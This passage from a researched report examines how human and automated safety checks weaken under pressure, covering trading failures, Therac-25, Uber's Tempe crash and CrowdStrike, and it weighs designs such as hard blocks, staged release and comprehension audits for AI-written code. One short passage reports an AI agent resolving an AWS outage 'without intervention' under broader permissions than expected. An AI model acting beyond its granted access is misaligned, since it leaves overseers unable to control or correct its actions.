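Firms also usually settle, so their side rarely becomes public. Knight and Goldman both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, except that Knight admitted the SEC had jurisdiction. A commentator in the National Law Review argued that Goldman might have defended its procedures as reasonable but imperfect, and that regulators tend to judge procedures by whether they prevented a highly public failure. This criticism applies less to Citigroup, whose own auditors had identified several weaknesses before the accident. But the PRA chose which audit findings to describe, and some of those weaknesses had nothing to do with the accident.

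Findings are more favourable for firms that regulators had not singled out for an accident. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many ran these controls on an internal server that blocked orders breaching a limit. The firms' assessments of their own compliance had improved since a similar review in 2018.

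The weaknesses were mostly in how people managed the controls. At some firms it was unclear who was responsible for a control, policies were out of date, or compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. In some cases a few people had to investigate a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse, the kind of overload that leads to rubber-stamping. Some firms guarded against this by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, or formal assurances that they would make the required improvements.

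The review is useful evidence that Knight and Citigroup were not typical, but it covered only ten firms, and none of the three accidents involved a firm that traded only with its own money. The FCA also relied mainly on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. A year before Knight's controls failed, its self-assessment had found that they complied.

A better test would be to send deliberately mistaken orders through a copy of a firm's systems and measure what share the controls catch. Citigroup had tested its controls one system at a time. The PRA criticised it for never testing what happened when a trader overrode a soft block by mistake and the order continued through the other systems.

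## Accident reports from medical machines, driverless cars and software updates

The failures at Knight, Goldman and Citigroup cost money. Weakened or missing checks have also contributed to deaths involving a radiation machine and a driverless test car, and to millions of computers crashing in one morning.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a cancer-treatment machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which installed eleven in the US and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson's *Medical Devices* notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the evidence on how AECL developed and tested the software is incomplete.

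The machine could treat a patient with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because the beam passed through a metal target and a filter that absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter, the patient received a huge dose.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL left much of the job to software and did not duplicate all the hardware. Leveson and Turner say that companies increasingly thought hardware interlocks weren't worth the expense, or trusted software more, but they don't document AECL's reasons. AECL apparently left software errors out of its 1983 safety analysis. It estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion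 and gave no justification for the number.

AECL weakened another check because operators wanted to work faster. An operator set up part of the treatment by hand beside the patient, then typed the settings again at a console outside the room. The machine would not start if the two didn't match. Operators complained that the typing took too long, so before installing the first machine AECL let them copy the existing values by pressing the return key. Copied values always match, so the comparison could no longer reveal a wrong value set by hand.

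The machine also stopped often. After a serious fault the operator had to reset everything, but after a lesser one they could resume by pressing "P", up to five times. The screen showed messages such as "Malfunction 54", and the operator's manual did not explain the codes. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that they had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. They had also learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

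On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, went back to correct it, and pressed return through the remaining fields. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming error meant that it could miss a correction made during that time. The practised operator finished within the eight seconds, leaving the machine with a dangerous mixture of settings. It stopped with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator did not know that the patient had felt a shock and was getting up. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the patient received a second shock. The patient died five months after the accident. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 rads in a typical treatment.

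The missing hardware interlocks mattered more than the habit of pressing "P". A more careful operator could not have prevented the first burst, and the display wrongly suggested that the patient had received too little. Three weeks later the same fault occurred with another patient in Tyler. This time the operator heard a loud noise over the repaired intercom and rushed into the room, but that patient also died. The habit probably added to the harm in some of the accidents. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator had pressed "P" four times while the screen showed "no dose".

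After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults require a full reset instead of a one-key restart. It also asked for an independent check of the turntable's position. AECL reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three and did not install the independent check. The first Tyler accident came less than five months after the regulator's letter.

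AECL finally changed the design in 1987. According to Leveson and Turner, the changes included a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of unsafe radiation, whatever the software is doing. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups in machines that still have them.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

The person in a driverless test car has the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people do badly. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is the main account of what happened when Uber relied on such monitoring.

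Uber at first put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat, watching the road and ready to take over. The other sat alongside with a laptop, following the car's path and noting unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It had fitted a tablet that simplified the note-taking, and it told investigators that using one person let it increase the number of test cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

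Two automatic safeguards were also weakened. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Uber's own software waited one second after detecting an emergency before braking hard, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The driver got no warning during that second. If the software's maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car sounded an alarm and slowed only gradually.

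On the night of 18 March 2018, a pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The driver was streaming a television show on a phone.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Sensors detect the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | Car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver would probably see her |
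| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking could stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | Software detects an emergency and delays braking |
| About 1 | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | Driver starts to steer away |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her. The software had never identified her as a pedestrian, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been.

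Uber could have found out that its drivers were not watching the road, because each car had a camera facing the driver. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance award in late 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

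The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause and called it "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people watch a system less closely because it rarely fails. It also found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or acted effectively against it. The driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so complacency is plausible. But the published findings don't show how the driver's attention changed over those trips, and streaming a show is a deliberate choice rather than a lapse. The 18 earlier cases are better evidence that the problem went beyond one careless employee. There were probably more such cases, since supervisors checked so few recordings.

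A second person might have noticed the pedestrian or objected to the phone. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person took away a layer of safety and gave the driver more to do. It did not compare phone use in cars with one and two people, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In Skitka's flight simulations, a co-pilot made no significant difference to how often students missed problems.

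Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with two people in each car. A new camera system chimed and alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay from its own software. It reported no increase in false alarms, although it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

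CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Its Windows program runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated this software. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind of update, called Rapid Response Content, contained patterns for recognising new attacks and was designed to respond to threats at "operational speed". An automatic validator checked each of these updates, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and customers could not choose when to receive them.

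The fault began in February 2024, when a new version of the program introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests missed the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The first four patterns that CrowdStrike released, in March and April, also used a wildcard there.

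On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator also expected 21 values, so it approved the pattern. But the 21st value was missing, and when the program tried to read it, the program went past the end of the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then the update had put more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

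CrowdStrike says it decided to release the patterns based on the tests in March, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. Those releases were weak evidence, because four successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 53%, and none of the four had used the part of the program that failed.

CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern and releases it in stages, starting with a small group of computers and pausing after each stage to look for problems. It also lets customers choose when and where to install these updates. Staging would probably have limited the damage in July, because affected machines crashed soon after receiving the update. If the first stage had covered 1% of the 8 million machines, about 80,000 would have crashed. But staging makes the remaining customers wait longer for protection against new attacks, which may be why the company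 had treated these updates differently.

### Bringing a sign-off back

Uber restored a human check after an accident by returning to two people. Amazon is a more recent but less clear case. In December 2025 its cloud-computing business, AWS, had an outage that affected a tool customers use to track their spending. The Stack cites a senior employee who told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon blames a misconfigured role, which had given an engineer broader permissions than expected, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool. But it also says it has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems.

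Amazon's peer review rule may be a new check rather than a restored one. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that Amazon employees using Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, did not always have a colleague review its output. The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent.

In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, Ars Technica republished a Financial Times story as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). It described an internal briefing note that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other factors. The Decoder, citing the same story, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements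 for engineers working with AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. This could fit Amazon's denial if the friction applied to all changes to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. The peer review at AWS is therefore well supported, but the requirement for senior approval remains disputed. Amazon has not published figures showing whether either measure prevented outages.

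### Which checks had eroded

In the three main accidents, seven checks were missing or had weakened.

| Check | What happened to it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25: hardware interlocks | Software replaced many of them | Not documented |
| Therac-25: typing the settings twice | AECL let operators copy them | Typing took too long |
| Therac-25: response to fault messages | Operators resumed by habit | Frequent faults that had seemed harmless |
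| Uber: second person in the car | Uber removed the role | More test cars, simpler note-taking |
| Uber: Volvo's emergency braking | Switched off in autonomous mode | Technical conflicts with Uber's system |
| Uber: driver's attention to the road | Driver watched a phone | Automation complacency, according to the NTSB |
| CrowdStrike: staged release of patterns | No sign that it existed before | Not stated, but speed was a design aim |

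Pressure to work faster or do more is documented for the Therac-25's data entry and for the second person in Uber's test cars. It is also a plausible reason why CrowdStrike didn't stage its release, but the company doesn't say that it considered doing so and rejected it as too slow.

The Therac-25 and Uber's car had both lost automatic safeguards, so safety depended more on their operators. But routine gave the operators less reason to expect trouble, and they became less attentive. An engineer who removes an interlock because an operator is watching should therefore ask how closely the operator will still watch after a year of uneventful work.

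CrowdStrike's check could fail without anyone becoming careless. The company checked its updates differently depending on what they contained. It stresses that the patterns in some updates are configuration data and "not code", but they could still crash a computer.

### Accidents that leave a report and changes that don't

Accident reports make a weakened check look more dangerous than it is, because nobody investigates the places where the same change did no harm. Suppose 1,000 organisations drop a second check and 1,000 similar ones keep it, and five in each group have a serious accident. Investigators would find a dropped check in five of the ten accidents and might well list it as a contributing factor, although dropping it had made no difference. To discover that, someone would also have to count the 995 organisations that dropped the check and had no serious accident.

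Even in these cases, most uses ended safely. The clinic in Tyler treated more than 500 patients on the Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, though many of those trips may have had two people on board. On the previous lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, the driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Without the crash, probably no one would have watched the recording of that glance.

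Harm can go unreported too. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns after treatment in late 1985, AECL told the hospital that its machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it already knew about the Hamilton accident. The hospital considered the patient's heating pad as an explanation and eventually recorded the cause as unknown. Published accidents can therefore make a weakened check look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous.

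As at Citigroup, some warnings came before the accident, so they don't depend on hindsight. The Canadian regulator objected to the Therac-25's one-key restart before anyone in Tyler was hurt, and Uber had caught drivers using phones before the crash. But other warnings may have been followed by no accident, and investigators had no reason to look for those.

Comparisons within a case are stronger evidence, because they can show what a check would have done. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash 20 times with its emergency braking switched on, varying how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But in a British research group's track test with a dummy, the standard car also avoided the collision or slowed sharply.

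The best comparison is between AECL's Therac-25 and its older Therac-20. After the Tyler accidents with the Therac-25, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same programming error in the Therac-20. The error had injured nobody on the older machine, because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. The only signs had been blown fuses and tripped breakers, up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began practising on the machine.

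## Designs that kept working, and the evidence for each

The table lists eight designs meant to keep a check working when people are busy, ordered from the strongest evidence to the weakest. One is the hard block, such as the Therac-20's circuits, which worked whether or not the operator was paying attention.

| Design | Erosion it mainly resists | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks that a hurried person cannot lift | Rubber-stamping | Market-wide trading halts; comparisons within accidents |
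| Planted test items | Rubber-stamping | Experiments; four years of airport records |
| Speed targets paired with a measure of depth | Rubber-stamping | A randomised trial that measured effort, not errors caught |
| Fewer, larger decisions | Rubber-stamping caused by overload | Company records without a fair comparison |
| Staged release and error budgets | None, but they limit harm after a gate fails | Accident cases for staging; argument for error budgets |
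| Machine guards that suit the job | Bypassing | Surveys of defeated guards |
| Emergency overrides that expire | Loosened thresholds, bypassing | Argument, and accidents at firms without them |
| Random audits and comprehension audits | Rubber-stamping | Argument |

### Blocks that a hurried person cannot lift

A hard block enforces a limit that someone set on a quiet day, so nobody has to apply it under pressure. US stock markets have one for all share trading. Once a second, software compares the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, with its previous close. A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Before 2020, such a halt had happened only once, in October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, it happened four times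 in eight trading days.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and their industry advisers, reviewed those days and concluded that the halts had worked as intended. On 16 March the index passed the 7% limit one second after the market opened, too quickly for a person to decide whether to halt trading. Each time, the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. CME, a futures exchange, had no automatic link, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard about the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. A minute is fast for a manual stop, but CME's staff were already on the call and only had to follow the rule, without deciding whether to stop trading.

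It is less certain that the halts did any good. Prices swung less after trading resumed, and the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also found that prices stabilised on average after the halts. Both findings come from organisations that run or represent the exchanges. Prices might have settled anyway, and there was no similar market without halts to compare them with. On three of the four days the index closed more than 7% down, so the pause did not end the selling.

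The main objection to trading halts is that they may cause the panic they are meant to stop. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes prices towards the limit. MIT Sloan describes a mathematical model, "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", in which simply having a halt rule generally lowers prices. By contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020, though four halts in one crisis are too few to settle the question.

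The case for hard blocks is simpler within a single firm. Citigroup had a block on total order value in New York that would have stopped the mistaken basket in London had it applied there. After the accident, Citigroup cut its hard limit on each share in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

People who can't remove a block may still work around it if the work has to be done. An earlier Citigroup incident, in May 2018, shows how this can go wrong even when nobody breaks a rule. A client was moving about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange refused any single order above €20 million and rejected both. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, which they split into two smaller orders, and they got the first, for 2 million shares, into the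 closing auction. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Splitting the order was a normal way to meet the limit, but staff did it by hand just before the close, without knowing that the sale had been rejected. Citigroup later made its software check orders against each exchange's limits.

A hard block needs a limit that legitimate work rarely reaches. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group opposed lowering the first trigger for a trading halt from a 7% market fall to 5%, because the industry had previously had trouble with triggers that were too low. But a block that rarely operates can stop working without anyone noticing, as Knight Capital's retired trading function did. The stock markets test their halt system four times a year, and the group recommended that important trading firms take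 part in at least one test.

An automatic block can also fail because the measurement it relies on is wrong. The market-wide halt depends on a single index, so the group recommended that a separate organisation calculate it independently. Citigroup had no such protection in 2022, when one missing price misled the trader.

### Planted test items

Airports test baggage screeners on the job. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. The added images make threats less rare, which should make screeners less likely to miss them, and also let airports measure the catch rate.

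*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. The average catch rate rose over the four years and came close to the maximum. Part of the rise may have come from screeners recognising images they had seen before, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year.

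The airport also ran a harder test by sending people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of the items hidden in bags in 1,184 such tests. Those who scored higher on planted images also caught more of the real items. For a screener with a 79% chance of catching a real item, a planted-image score one standard deviation higher corresponds to a chance of about 85%. Planted-image scores therefore reflect the ability to catch real items, but screeners caught a larger share of the planted images, so that catch rate overstates how safe the checkpoint is.

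These records show that the human check kept working, but they don't show that planting items was the reason, because every screener saw planted items and there is no comparison group. Screeners also changed position about every 20 minutes and had regular training, which may have helped. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites much worse results from other tests of baggage screeners, with miss rates as high as 95%.

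Experiments provide better evidence of cause. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only a tenth of the 250 displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays, either all or half of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less, but the students took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no T.

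However, planted items mainly help people find things that resemble them. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O and improved most on the letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that the planted letters drew attention towards similar shapes without making people search more of the display. By analogy, testing a reviewer with commands that delete files may do little to help them notice a command that leaks a password.

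Planted items have other weaknesses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people screen each image. That is a demanding comparison, because a second reader is expensive, but it suggests that planted items are not clearly better than the second reader they might replace. Planted items can also be easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested security officers with images from an international airport, some of which looked artificial. Buser and colleagues put the share that looked unrealistic at about a third. They also warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious item was not planted may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

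Feedback on planted items can also make reviewers too suspicious. Caruso and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer.

Many workplaces handle too few items to measure individuals with planted ones. Buser and colleagues found that ranking screeners even roughly took about 100 planted items each, and more as scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart. The average screener saw 345 in six months. A programmer who reviews 40 changes a month, 3% of them planted, would need about seven years to see 100. A software company could still use planted changes to measure a whole team, but it would have to make sure none reached customers.

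### Speed targets paired with a measure of depth

An organisation that rewards fast approvals can also measure whether people still examine what they approve. Meta (2022) describes doing this in code review. In early 2021, half of its code changes waited no more than a few hours for reviewers, but the slowest quarter could wait a day. *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports that 84.7% of developers surveyed at Meta were satisfied with waiting times, and that their satisfaction depended mostly on their slowest reviews. Meta therefore set out to shorten the slowest waits. To guard against rubber-stamping, it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a change.

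Meta's tools sped up reviews. A program that reminded people about overdue reviews cut the average wait by 7% and the share of changes that waited more than three days by 12%. Another tool, which offered reviewers a new change as soon as they finished one, increased the number of review actions per day by 17%. This tool could easily encourage people to click through changes without reading them, but Meta's account gives no figures under either tool for Eyeball Time, the time reviewers spend looking at a change.

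Some evidence comes from a third tool, which suggests who should review a change. Meta tested a new version in a randomised trial on 82,000 changes. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that the new version chose reviewers more accurately and that the time they spent on each change did not fall significantly. With so many changes, the trial would probably have detected a large drop. By contrast, *Nudge* (2020), which describes Microsoft's earlier reminder tool, assumes that faster reviews were just as good and leaves the question to later research.

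Time spent looking measures effort, so these trials don't show whether reviewers caught as many faults. Reviewers can also easily inflate Eyeball Time by leaving a change open on the screen, so it would soon become less informative if a company based bonuses on it.

Measuring review depth can show managers that reviewers are overloaded, but it doesn't give reviewers more time. In 2022 Meta wrote that "every diff [code change] must be reviewed, without exception". By 2026 the volume of AI-written code had grown so much that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and Meta was letting RADAR, its automated review system, merge some changes that no person had reviewed. Meta made that decision openly and stated the conditions, which is better than having reviewers approve changes they haven't had time to review properly.

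### Fewer, larger decisions

Another way to protect reviewers' attention is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that people read what they are shown when there is less of it. Removing harmless prompts also makes dangerous ones a larger share of what reviewers see. Suppose a developer gets 200 permission prompts a day and one is dangerous. If software handles 180 of the harmless ones, the dangerous prompt becomes one in 20.

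Larger decisions don't guarantee closer attention, though. The change advisory boards in the British regulator's study decided only on major changes and still approved nearly all of them, probably because there were too many. Making the work itself larger also adds risk, because DORA found that bigger releases tend to fail more often. Having someone read a short plan before the work begins avoids this problem, but requiring a single signature on a month of finished changes does not.

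Something else then has to handle the small decisions, and at Meta, RADAR does this for low-risk code changes. It normally merges an AI-written change without a human reviewer only if the change passes fixed rules, a risk score and a review by a language model, which must rate its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. The change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. RADAR-reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

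Those ratios are weak evidence of how well RADAR reviews code, because it accepts only changes that already look safe. They would be low even if its language model approved every change it received. A fair test would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to RADAR or to a person. The figures do show that Meta could take a large number of decisions away from reviewers without an obvious rise in harm. DORA also recommends sorting changes by risk, because people can't concentrate on the difficult ones if every change goes through the same process.

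The most serious objection to automated checks is that they may share the blind spots of what they check. Suppose an AI tool writes 1,000 faulty changes, its own tests catch 90% of them, and the rest go to an AI reviewer that also catches 90% of faulty changes in general. If the two checks fail independently, 10 faulty changes get through. If the reviewer misses everything the tests missed, 100 get through, the same number as without a reviewer. CrowdStrike's validator approved the faulty update because both relied on the same wrong assumption. Anthropic's experiment with testers and a classifier showed that a human check can share a machine's blind spots too.

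Checks are more likely to fail independently if they use different information or methods. RADAR's fixed rules, for example, can send a change to a person based on which files it touches, regardless of the language model's assessment of the code. An organisation can measure how often two checks miss the same faults by planting faults and counting how many get past both.

### Staged release and error budgets

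Staged release is designed on the assumption that some bad changes will pass every check. The organisation gives a change to a small group first, watches for trouble, and automatically restores the old version if a measurement such as the crash rate gets worse. This makes a weak approval step less dangerous, though it doesn't stop the step from weakening.

Suppose the first stage covers a share *s* of users and has a probability *d* of revealing a fault before the release continues. If everyone else then receives the change at once, the average share of users exposed to a faulty change is:

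exposure = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

If an update goes to 1% of computers first, and monitoring has a 90% chance of catching a fault at that stage, a faulty update reaches about 11% of computers on average. Shrinking the first stage to 0.1% lowers that average only to about 10%, while keeping it at 1% and raising the chance of detection to 99% lowers the average to about 2%. Good monitoring therefore matters more than a very small first stage. A stage can also be too small to reveal a fault. If a fault affects one computer in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 computers has less than a 10% chance of including an affected one.

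CrowdStrike's accident is the clearest case for staging, because the affected machines crashed soon after they received the update. Staging would have worked less well against the Therac-25's fault, which appeared only when an operator corrected a setting within eight seconds. Even if a company can restore its old code in minutes, it can't take back a leaked password or a completed trade. The evidence that staging limits harm comes mostly from single cases like CrowdStrike's. Meta also releases its code in stages, so RADAR's low incident rate may partly reflect safeguards that come after the review.

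An error budget applies the same idea over a longer period. A team agrees in advance how much failure it will accept, and stops releasing new features when it reaches that limit. If a service must work 99.9% of the time, its budget over 30 days is about 43 minutes of failure. While some budget remains, the team can release quickly without asking permission each time, so nobody has to judge each release under pressure. If quality falls, releases eventually slow down even if reviewers have stopped reading the changes.

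The case for error budgets rests mainly on this argument. The closest thing to an error budget in Meta's account is the rule that a runbook (a preset instruction for AI-written changes) can no longer skip human review if it has recently caused an incident. Meta permanently blocks some of these runbooks. It also caps the number of changes most runbooks can merge automatically each day, which limits the damage a faulty one can do before someone notices. Meta doesn't report the effect of these rules separately from the rest of RADAR.

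An error budget works poorly against rare disasters. Knight Capital could have stayed within an error budget for years and still lost $460 million in 45 minutes. The budget also depends on managers refusing to make exceptions, which will be most tempting when an important release is due. Software can enforce the stop as a hard block, but people may then blame outages on other teams or not report them.

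### Machine guards that suit the job

Workers have less reason to bypass a guard that lets them do every part of the job. For example, a machine can have a setting mode in which it moves slowly with the guard open, and only while the worker holds down a button. The worker can then watch a tool approach the metal without tampering with the guard's switch. A window or camera can help when the worker only needs a better view.

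The German surveys support this approach indirectly. Of the 100 machines on which workers had defeated a guard for automatic running, 60 provided no safe way to do the manual work involved. But those figures leave out machines that nobody tampered with, so the benefit of a better design could be small or large. If half of all similar machines in use lacked a safe way to do the work, workers would be tampering with those machines 1.5 times as often as with the others. If only a fifth lacked one, it would be six times as often. To find out, someone would have to inspect the machines with intact guards too.

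Providing a safe way to do the work doesn't stop everyone from working unsafely, since the other 40 machines already had one. Someone paid by the piece may prefer the faster, unsafe method to a slow mode. Workers can also get round the guard by leaving the machine in the new mode.

Making a check easier can also make it useless, as when the Therac-25's manufacturer let operators copy the treatment settings instead of typing them a second time. A better design would have kept the two sets of values independent, for instance by having sensors read the settings operators made beside the patient.

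### Emergency overrides that expire

People sometimes have good reasons to override a check. An engineer may need to repair a failed payment system at night when nobody is available to approve the change. If the rules don't allow this, the engineer may borrow a colleague's password or keep a permanent exemption for next time. A controlled override lets the engineer go ahead but records who used it and why, expires after a few hours, and sends the record to a reviewer.

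The automatic end is useful because people forget to restore a control after an emergency. Citigroup raised its limit on price moves for the volatile markets of March 2020, and the higher limit was still in place more than two years later. If the change had expired every 30 days, someone would have had to justify renewing it about 26 times. Managers also need the review to tell whether traders are overriding too many warnings, and Citigroup didn't have one.

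These cases show what can happen without a controlled override, but not that one would have worked. Citigroup's staff might have renewed the higher limit every month by habit. Reviewing overrides is also an approval step, and it can weaken like any other. A manager can look properly at five overrides a month but will probably skim 500. A large number of overrides is still a useful sign that the limit is wrong or the normal process is too slow.

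An override that expires can't help when the harm happens within minutes, as it did after the Goldman employee lifted the circuit breakers. Such controls would need a second person to approve the override before it takes effect, which brings back the delay the override was meant to avoid.

DORA suggests reducing the need for overrides instead, by making the regular approval process fast and reliable enough for emergencies. Emergency changes would then go through the same tests and leave the same records as any other change, and people would have less reason to call ordinary work an emergency. The advice is sensible, but DORA presents it as a goal and does not report how often it reduces the misuse of emergency routes.

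### Random audits and comprehension audits

An organisation can check a sample of approved work without delaying the rest. Some trading firms recheck a sample of closed alerts, for example. Reviewers who know that someone may recheck their decisions have a reason to read the items they review. Random audits are a poor way to find rare errors, though. If one approved item in 1,000 is bad, even a perfect auditor would have to recheck about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of finding one.

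In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing whether people understand the work they approve, because a failure to understand it is likely to be much more common than a bad item. Their *comprehension audits* are for companies that build the most advanced AI systems, where AI now writes most of the code. An auditor chooses a substantial piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and studies it without telling the people responsible. The company then gets short notice of a meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes. The people who directed the work must explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions.

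At least one person in the group has to understand each important aspect of the work, and the auditor looks for evidence that they understood it when the group approved the work. The group doesn't have to explain things that nobody in the field understands, such as the root causes of a model's behaviour. If the group fails the audit, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the group fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases.

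A small random sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Even 17 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 16%. Bodkin and colleagues suggest auditing some projects at random and others because they show signs of trouble, such as few review comments.

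Nobody has tested comprehension audits in practice, and the proposal describes its own grading rules as immature. The premise is that people will work harder to understand what they approve if they may have to explain it. The earlier accountability experiments support this for students but not for professional pilots.

Understanding the work doesn't guarantee a good decision. The engineers on the space shuttle's booster joints had analysed the damage for years and could explain why they considered it acceptable. They might have passed a comprehension audit. Such an audit would be more likely to expose a team that had approved thousands of lines of AI-written code without reading them.

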